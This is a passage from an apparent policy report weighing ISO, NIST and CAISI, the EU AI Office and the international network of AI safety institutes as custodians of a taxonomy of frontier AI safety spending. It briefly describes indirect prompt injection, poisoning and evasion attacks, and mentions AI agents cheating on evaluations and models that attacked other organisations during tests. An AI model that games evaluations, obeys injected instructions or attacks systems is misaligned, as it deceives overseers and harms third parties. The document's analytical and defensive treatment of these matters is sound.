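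China's participation is a further advantage. China votes on the committee and supplies the head of its working group on computational methods. China's standards body could adopt a finished taxonomy as a national standard, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai could not dismiss it as written without China. They could still ignore it, since ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The interviewees said few organisations had adopted international AI standards, partly because of competition from similar guidance by industry groups, including the Frontier Model Forum, and by government institutes.

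Paid access would weaken a taxonomy whose purpose is to let outsiders check companies' claims. National bodies usually sell standards, and DIN charged from €20.60 even for the draft amendment on generative AI. An investor could afford that, but a volunteer or a journalist should not have to buy the rules behind a published safety share. ISO lets anyone read the terms and definitions in its standards online, but the paid text would normally hold the counting rules and worked examples. ISO and IEC give away some JTC 1 standards and would need to do the same for this one.

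### How close the work has come to frontier models

By late 2026 SC 42 was working on generative AI but had done little on the risks specific to the most capable models. Its 2025 plan included guidance on generative AI applications and, within 12 months, work on data for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The working group on computational methods put a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work). The plan doesn't mention dangerous capability evaluations or AI control, two categories that a safety taxonomy would need from the start.

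Roberts and Ziosi concluded that bodies such as ISO should handle well-established problems and work with faster institutions on new technical ones. They studied bias in language models and did not claim that their findings apply to every area, but the slow progress of the generative AI amendment fits their conclusion. Under that approach, another body would run the taxonomy for a few years and then bring the stable parts to SC 42, where China and more than 40 other countries could vote on them. The early versions would still need to gain acceptance without that vote.

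## NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, publishes free technical guidance, and already prepares draft texts for standards committees such as SC 42. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit that tests companies' AI models, sometimes before release. NIST has long experience of writing definitions and CAISI has regular contact with frontier developers, so together they could supply both kinds of expertise that a custodian needs. But neither can require companies to report anything, and the White House has repeatedly intervened in CAISI's work.

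### A measurement agency and a testing centre

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, one of several government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research, according to SSTI, a non-profit that follows US science policy. A NIST presentation (2026) lists CAISI's priorities in March 2026 as spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries.

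The center's name changed again after President Trump told federal agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI is now officially CAISSI, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its six tasks. They include voluntary agreements with developers, tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign systems. None of the six concerns companies' safety staff or budgets, and neither NIST nor the center appears to have ever classified or counted safety spending.

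Neither body could demand the figures, since NIST does not regulate AI developers and CAISI works with them by agreement. However, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics and the Census Bureau run an annual survey of business R&D that companies must answer by law. NIST could write the categories and the survey could collect the figures, though the two agencies would normally publish totals, not individual companies' figures.

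### How NIST built a taxonomy of attacks

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI systems that learn from data and defences against them, is a good example of how it develops shared terms. NIST published a first draft in October 2019 and a new one in March 2023, and invited public comments on both. It issued the finished *Adversarial Machine Learning* in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft, and a revised edition in March 2025, less than 15 months later. That revision was quick by the standards of SC 42's vocabulary.

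The taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of learning at which the attack happens. For example, an evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output, while a poisoning attack corrupts the training data. The 2025 edition also gives attacks identification numbers. A spending taxonomy would benefit from such numbers too, because readers could follow a category from one version to the next even if its name changed.

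Some attacks can serve several goals. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read, perhaps to steal private data or to make the model give false answers. NIST can discuss the attack under each goal, but a budget taxonomy would have to count spending on defenses against it only once.

A NIST scientist, a professor at Northeastern University and two employees of Robust Intelligence, a company that sold protection for AI systems, wrote the first edition. One person each from the US and British AI institutes joined them for the revision. No author came from a frontier developer. Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in how seriously people took attacks on AI systems, but no company's reported figures depended on the categories. A taxonomy of safety spending would affect such figures, so it would need stricter limits on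 who could draft it.

The taxonomy shows that NIST can draft categories, consult on them and revise them. It offers less evidence about whether NIST could do a custodian's other tasks, because nobody needed NIST to rule on a particular company's project or to recalculate old figures when the categories changed.

### Early drafts for standards bodies

In 2025 NIST began a pilot to prepare "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it writes with input from interested groups and then hands to a standards body. One draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation, the methods for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. A task group in the NIST AI Consortium is working on that draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Another group is writing standard templates for documenting datasets,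 models and tests.

A taxonomy of safety work could reach SC 42 by the same route, perhaps after NIST had spent a year or two writing and testing the categories. But NIST would then lose control of the wording, and someone would still have to decide how to classify borderline cases while the committee deliberated.

The zero-draft process also gives its participants the influence over agendas that Wei and colleagues' interviewees considered so important. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the consortium has about 280 members, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and invited more organisations to join on a first-come,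 first-served basis. This lets small organisations join but does not balance companies against universities and charities. If NIST used the consortium to draft a spending taxonomy, it should at least publish who proposed each category.

### What companies let CAISI see

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements that developers can decline to sign. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and said CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect its new mission. Developers often provide models with weakened or no safeguards so that testers can see the worst the models could do. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased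 models.

This is good evidence that companies would trust CAISI with confidential information, since an unreleased model without safeguards is probably more sensitive than a headcount. But the companies also gain from the tests, which can reveal weaknesses before release, and they have no such reason to disclose their budgets. The announcement does not mention staff or spending, so CAISI would need new terms to ask for either. If companies supplied figures, CAISI could probably withhold them under the exemption for confidential commercial information in US freedom-of-information law.

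The public record of these agreements is poor. The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, as Gold and Holmes (2026) reported in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is a worrying precedent, because a custodian of the taxonomy would have to keep every old version and ruling available.

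### Whether CAISI has enough money and expertise

Official figures support the reports that CAISI is short of money. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) gives a base of $11 million and shows a request for $28 million in 2027. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources".

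CAISI also lacks a secure basis in law. A bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would write it into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee advanced the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, which he thought closer to the eventual need, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure. Without such a law, an administration can rename CAISI or change its priorities without a vote in Congress, as the current one has done.

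The rest of NIST may have to shrink as CAISI grows. The administration's 2027 request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and a House draft proposed slightly less. A taxonomy would depend on those laboratories' specialists in measurement and terminology at least as much as on CAISI's testers. NIST said it would protect AI among other priorities, but developing a list of spending categories would have to compete with work the administration has already requested. IFP, a think tank that reviewed CAISI's duties under the government's AI Action Plan, argued that CAISI does not yet have the means to fulfil them.

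The claim that CAISI lacks expertise is weaker. Transformer reports that people widely credit CAISI with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST lists alongside a report that organises findings from workshops and published research. CAISI has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. This experience would help a custodian decide boundary cases that involve testing.

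CAISI's small size matters more. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the budget gap at about eight to one. Kratsios acknowledged that specialists could easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately or found some in classified tests, so these documents are not a full measure of its work. A few extra staff could maintain a taxonomy, but CAISI would struggle to do it by adding the work to its existing testers' jobs.

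### Independence from the companies

Congress funds NIST and CAISI, so, like the OECD, they do not depend on developers' fees. Developers can still influence them in other ways. CAISI depends on developers for access to models, recruits from them, and officially serves as their contact in government. It also benefits from their political support. ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing.

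None of this proves capture, since OpenAI may want competent government testers, and a former OpenAI researcher may be better able than most people to tell when the company is exaggerating its safety work. But CAISI relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so it has a reason not to antagonise them. If it ruled that a developer could not count its mixed training as safety work, the developer might delay CAISI's access to its next model. Giving the taxonomy to a separate team at NIST would reduce this pressure, because the people who wrote the rules would not need developers' help with testing.

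### Independence from the White House

Political control is a more immediate problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

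In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, and ABC News described the halt as still in force in November. But NIST's website lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June. The halt may have begun later that month, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model. Either would be awkward for a custodian of the taxonomy, which needs to publish rulings about every company on the same terms.

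Several proposals during 2026 could have changed CAISI's role. A draft executive order in May would have let the government examine powerful models for up to 90 days before release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that the National Security Agency would have run classified evaluations, while NIST and other agencies would have helped define which models were covered. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, criticised the plan for having civilian agencies set the scope while an intelligence agency did the testing. The draft did at least recognise NIST's skill at definitions, which is the skill that matters for a taxonomy.

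Trump postponed that order hours before he was due to sign it, because he thought it might hold back American companies. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly called him that morning to object, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. In June Trump signed another order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September. CAISI has a role in the framework, but outsiders could not check how large that role is without the text.

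The administration considered creating a new AI regulator alongside CAISI, but the executive order to do so stalled. In July, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) described a plan for an independent regulator that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By August the administration was circulating a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation of companies with state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) also reported that progress had stopped. The stall spared CAISI a possible rival but gave it no new powers.

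The White House accord of 29 September gave CAISI no clear new role either. Companies agreed to hire auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance, though it could ask CAISI to do so.

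On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none from the Commerce Department. The group has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so its report should arrive around the start of February 2027. Clayton's appointment gave officials outside Commerce the lead in deciding what might happen to CAISI, though it did not itself change CAISI's legal position.

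Within days, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. About six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November ABC News described the new reporting line as informal. Some supporters thought it could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

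White House attention might help CAISI get figures from reluctant companies, but it would also give executives with access to the president a way to challenge a ruling they disliked. The dispute over Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models shows how little technical advice can matter. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models shortly before the government imposed export controls in June, yet Transformer reports that presidential advisers and business leaders had far more influence on the decision.

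The government has also changed NIST's terminology for political reasons. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide. In 2026 Trump's order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing. By the next day NIST had retitled its main AI web page, now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). The order kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being, but gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. If a taxonomy relied on the legal definition, Congress could change which companies and projects the taxonomy covered, and the custodian would have to restate earlier figures.

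### One country's agency and an international taxonomy

NIST has a strong technical reputation, and its cybersecurity guidance has users well beyond the United States. Members of Congress called it a "trusted and impartial leader" in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), though praise is to be expected in a funding request. If the five American-owned developers in the Future of Life Institute's index adopted a NIST definition, it would cover much of frontier AI development, and investors might then ask Mistral to use it too.

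China would be much harder to persuade. CAISI assesses the systems of America's adversaries and has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, which the taxonomy would also classify. Its official tasks include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards and resisting foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. A Chinese developer could reasonably doubt that CAISI would treat a disputed project fairly. Foreign governments and companies, including CAISI's partners in an international network, can comment on NIST's drafts but have no vote.

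NIST is therefore better suited to drafting the taxonomy than to maintaining it permanently. It could hold an open consultation, test whether different people classify the same projects the same way, and then pass the draft to a body where other countries can vote. Copyright would not be much of an obstacle, because US copyright law does not protect the work of federal employees. If a future administration changed the categories for political reasons, another organisation could keep using the earlier text.

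## The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises companies offering general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from their developers and fine them for false answers, which neither the OECD nor NIST can do. The Office has also brought together about 1,000 participants to draft a Code of Practice. But its powers come from the EU's AI Act, which is about the risks of models on the European market, and a company's safety budget matters under that law only indirectly.

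### A department of the Commission

The Office has no legal identity separate from the Commission. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the law defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission. If the Office maintained a taxonomy, its officials might write the rulings, but the Commission's political leaders could overrule them.

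According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has six units. One deals with regulation and compliance and another with AI safety, while others promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. The Office therefore both regulates developers and encourages Europeans to use AI. All 27 member states advise it through an AI Board, so France, the home of Mistral, has a formal say that the United States and China lack.

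Shortly before the new powers took effect, the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget allowed. Some of these may be among the 38 jobs Fortune reported. The advertised contracts last one year at first and six years at most, so the people who made a taxonomy's first rulings might all have left within six years. Later staff would need a very good written record to rule consistently.

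The Office has struggled to recruit. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it paid salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn over a million. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and its safety unit had no head at the time. The Office had still attracted a researcher from Oxford and RAND, a former Google employee and a specialist from the UK's AI institute. Transformer also cited a think tank, the Center for Future Generations, which estimated the Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half of what the UK institute started with. Maintaining a taxonomy would take only a handful of people, but the Office would have to draw them from a staff already short of specialists for enforcement.

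### What developers must do

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. They must test the model, including through simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

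The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the European Commission is reviewing this threshold.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 55, a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

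### Powers in force since August 2026

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission the power that would be most useful to a custodian of the taxonomy. The Commission can request a developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

If the answers are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Office test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that testers may need the same access as the developer's employees, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

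Article 93 covers corrective measures, which in extreme cases allow the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. The procedural rules also allow the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily in an emergency, before opening formal proceedings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A company can be fined just for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It has a right to reply before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

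A developer could be fined hundreds of millions of euros for inflating its safety headcount in reply to a valid request under Article 91, while giving the same false figure in the Future of Life Institute's survey would risk embarrassment.

### How the Commission has used them

Until August, the Office depended on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May 2026, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced a similar offer for its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson told IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the new powers would secure access to Mythos if needed.

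The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers the Commission did not name and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office. Several news reports merged the two sets, so the figure of 30 does not reliably show how many developers had to explain their safety measures.

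*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and no fine or compulsory model test appears to have followed by then. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". The Office is also building secure facilities to test models itself.

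The Commission made these first requests within four weeks, which shows that it will use its powers quickly. The published descriptions of the requests do not mention questions about safety staff or budgets.

### Whether the powers reach staff and spending

The Commission could probably ask for some staff numbers. If a developer claims to watch for misuse of a model around the clock but has only three people on the job, that number would help officials judge whether the developer is reducing the model's risks as Article 55 requires. A request for the salary of every interpretability researcher would be harder to justify, because many of these researchers may study unreleased models. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that arise from development.

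The Act also does not set a minimum for safety resources at these companies. It does require the Commission to give the Office, as the regulator, adequate "human, financial and technical resources", in the words of a European Parliament summary.

Measure 8.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to give "appropriate resources" to the people responsible for managing systemic risk, including staff, money and computing power. Signatories must also describe to the Office the resources they give to model evaluation teams. A company could meet both commitments without calculating its total spending on safety.

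A duty to have enough resources is different from a duty to report them by category. One developer might assign 40 people to test a model by hand while another assigns 15 who use automated tools, and both could have appropriate resources. If the second also counted the engineers who built its tools, it might report 50 people, and the Code has no rule for whether to compare 15 or 50 with the first developer's 40.

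Article 53 is a more promising precedent. It allows the Commission to set measurement methods that make companies' technical documentation "comparable and verifiable", particularly for training compute and energy consumption. These methods could standardise one possible total for calculating the share of computing devoted to safety, although training is only part of a company's research computing.

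The Commission can also amend the lists of required documentation as technology develops. Adding safety salaries would be legally risky, since the lists describe models and a developer could argue that salaries have little to do with technological change. The European Parliament or the member states could block the amendment. A revised Code could include staff and spending categories more easily because companies sign it voluntarily, but those that didn't sign would not have to use them.

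### How the Office settles shared definitions

The Office's definition of a general-purpose model shows how it sets the boundaries of a category. In 2025 it proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could produce text or images and its training took more than 10²² operations. Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance* reported that the Office considered computing power "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality but the best available basis for legal certainty. The Commission invited comments from industry, researchers and civil society until 22 May. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10²³ operations and required the model to generate language.

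In the proposal, a company could rebut the presumption with evidence that its model was narrower. A taxonomy could use similar presumptions, for example that an interpretability team's work is safety work unless the records show that the team mainly makes models cheaper to run. Most projects would then not need an individual ruling.

The Code of Practice tested the Office's method on a larger scale. Drafting began with a plenary meeting on 30 September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text with comments from about 1,000 participants. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final Code on 10 July 2025. They finished ten weeks after the Act's deadline, but the process was much faster than SC 42's amendment on generative AI.

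Developers had an additional way to influence the text, because the Commission invited them to workshops with the chairs as well as to the meetings open to all participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that this gave large companies privileged access, while civil society groups had to rely mostly on written comments and on voting for questions in crowded online meetings. The Commission replied that developers were the ones who would have to apply the Code, and said it would make minutes of the workshops available to the other participants.

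The difference in access is not really in dispute, since the Commission created it. It is harder to establish whether that difference distorted the Code without comparing the workshop minutes with the changes between the public drafts. A custodian that held similar workshops should publish the minutes, because companies would be explaining projects whose classification affects their reported safety share. Having independent chairs write the text would still be a safeguard that the Frontier Model Forum lacks.

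By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The first published list of signatories included no Chinese developers. Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had therefore accepted the safety chapter in its first months.

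The Code may also lose importance. Companies can rely on it until the EU publishes harmonised standards, which will probably come from JTC 21, the European committee whose industry majority is in dispute.

### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the social effects of AI. Rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require them to be independent of AI providers and entitle them to be paid for tasks the Office requests.

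The panel can alert the Office to systemic risks, and it advises on evaluation methods and on which models to classify as posing such risks. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer that the panel needs for its work, but it cannot send the request itself.

These experts could help a custodian with boundary cases by testing draft definitions on anonymised projects and checking, without relying on another developer, whether a developer's account of a mixed training run is plausible. But the panel's tasks do not include classifying budgets, and its published fields of experience do not include official statistics. It would need a new assignment and probably a few people who know how to maintain a classification.

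The Commission's rules for outside experts who test models would be worth copying. Officials must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert must declare any interests. The Commission can end the appointment if a later change casts serious doubt on the expert's independence.

### Protecting figures and publishing them

The Act protects trade secrets that companies give the Commission. Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that sensitive information goes confidentially to a small audience, while the public receives less. This protection might persuade a developer to disclose a budget that it would not put in a HAIP report.

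The protection is not absolute. When the Commission investigates a company, that company's outside lawyers and experts can normally read unredacted documents in the case file, including those from other companies. They must not pass the documents on to their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. If a developer's safety budget became evidence in an investigation of a rival, the rival's outside lawyers might therefore see it, but the rival's executives should not.

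The Commission might hold comparable figures for every major developer but be unable to publish them under the developers' names, as with national R&D statistics. Companies may also claim secrecy too broadly, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies as a problem for enforcement of the Act generally.

### Reach, resistance and neutrality

The Act applies to every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission therefore has authority over American and Chinese developers without their governments' agreement. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use, or sells it only outside the EU, may have no obligations to the Commission for it, even though a worldwide comparison should include the developer's safety spending on that model.

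Resistance outside Europe could limit the use of an EU taxonomy even where the Act applies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and CAISI has the official task of resisting such regulation from abroad. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 for industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight. However, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that frontier developers had expressed interest in using the Code as a baseline worldwide. Companies that already report to Brussels in one format would save work by using it elsewhere. The Office could promote the categories through the international network of AI safety institutes, to which it belongs, but other members would not have to adopt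 them.

Enforcement and classification would conflict even if every government cooperated. Suppose the Commission is investigating a developer for weak safeguards, and the developer asks whether its mixed training counts as safety work. A yes would raise the developer's reported safety share and might help its defence, while a no would help the Commission's case, so even an honest ruling would look suspect. Developers would also have their lawyers describe disputed projects, since a careless answer could lead to a fine, and the custodian would learn less about the work.

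Statistical offices avoid much of this problem by promising not to use a company's answers against it. The Commission could give the taxonomy to a separate team, but that team and the investigators would still answer to the same political leaders. The Commission would be more convincing if it used categories that another body maintained and reserved its powers for checking the figures that fall within the Act.

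## The international network of AI safety institutes

CAISI and the EU's AI Office belong to a network of public AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Some members test frontier models, and together they have studied why different teams get different results from the same test. But the network appears to have no staff or legal form of its own, so one of its members would have to maintain any taxonomy it adopted.

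### How the network began and who belongs to it

US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The US Department of Commerce announced the members' first meeting, held in San Francisco that November with the United States as inaugural chair. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding statement and were potential members, but Kenya took the last initial place.

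The members met again in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The same ten members appear in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute published after a later meeting in Seoul.

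China and India are the most important countries outside the network, though both have set up their own AI safety bodies. China's absence means that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have no home government in the network, and China would have the same objection to a taxonomy from this group as to one from the OECD.

### What it means to be a forum

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called itself a "forum" for technical experts and said its members would work together "in line with our mandates". Neither the statement nor the members' later announcements mention legal personality, a secretariat, a budget or a voting rule. The members may have private working arrangements, but a company that disputed a ruling could not rely on them.

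A body without legal personality cannot normally employ staff, own a copyright or sign a confidentiality agreement. One of the institutes would have to do these things for the network, and the coordinator is the obvious choice. But the UK's institute describes itself as the coordinator for 2026. If the role moved to another country, the new coordinator would have to take over the archive of rulings, and developers might have to agree again to share descriptions of their projects.

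The network has no published voting rule for settling disagreements. If six members wanted to count half the cost of RLHF as safety spending and four wanted to count none, it would be unclear whether the six would win. The category might stay unsettled for years, or members might publish national versions, and companies could then choose the version that made them look best.

The network can still produce agreed documents fairly quickly. About two months after San Diego, it published eight areas of consensus and five open questions about evaluating AI. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance and report each evaluation separately. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They would have to settle a similar question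 for a spending taxonomy, because readers cannot compare companies that fill in different forms.

By the Seoul meeting, the network had also completed its first best-practice guide, which is for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, which settings to keep constant, scoring, and record-keeping. As with NIST's taxonomy of attacks, no company's published figure depends on the guide's wording. The guide is also narrower in subject than some outsiders had hoped. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested that members seek consensus on companies' safety frameworks.

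### What the joint tests revealed

The institutes' first joint test, in October and November 2024, showed how easily teams can report different figures when they think they are following the same method. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on school maths problems and a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the scores.

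| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after checking (%) | Reading (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

For the maths test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these details, the American and Singaporean scores differed by 0.2 points.

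Debugging could not remove the difference in scores on the reading test, because the teams had deliberately written different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason and spent time refining its instructions, while the other teams used basic ones. The American team's F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it gives), was almost 10 points higher than the British team's. Both scores were correct, but the American one was closer to the model's best performance, and the British one to what the model does with little help.

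Safety budgets would produce disagreements about both facts and definitions. An auditor could correct a misread payroll record, but only the taxonomy's custodian could settle whether RLHF counts as safety work.

A second exercise, in February 2025, compared safeguards across ten languages. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes separate analyses for languages such as Farsi, Malay and Telugu. Singapore's institute tested two open models with more than 6,000 translated prompts, and both an AI model and human annotators assessed the answers. The AI scorer disagreed with the people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

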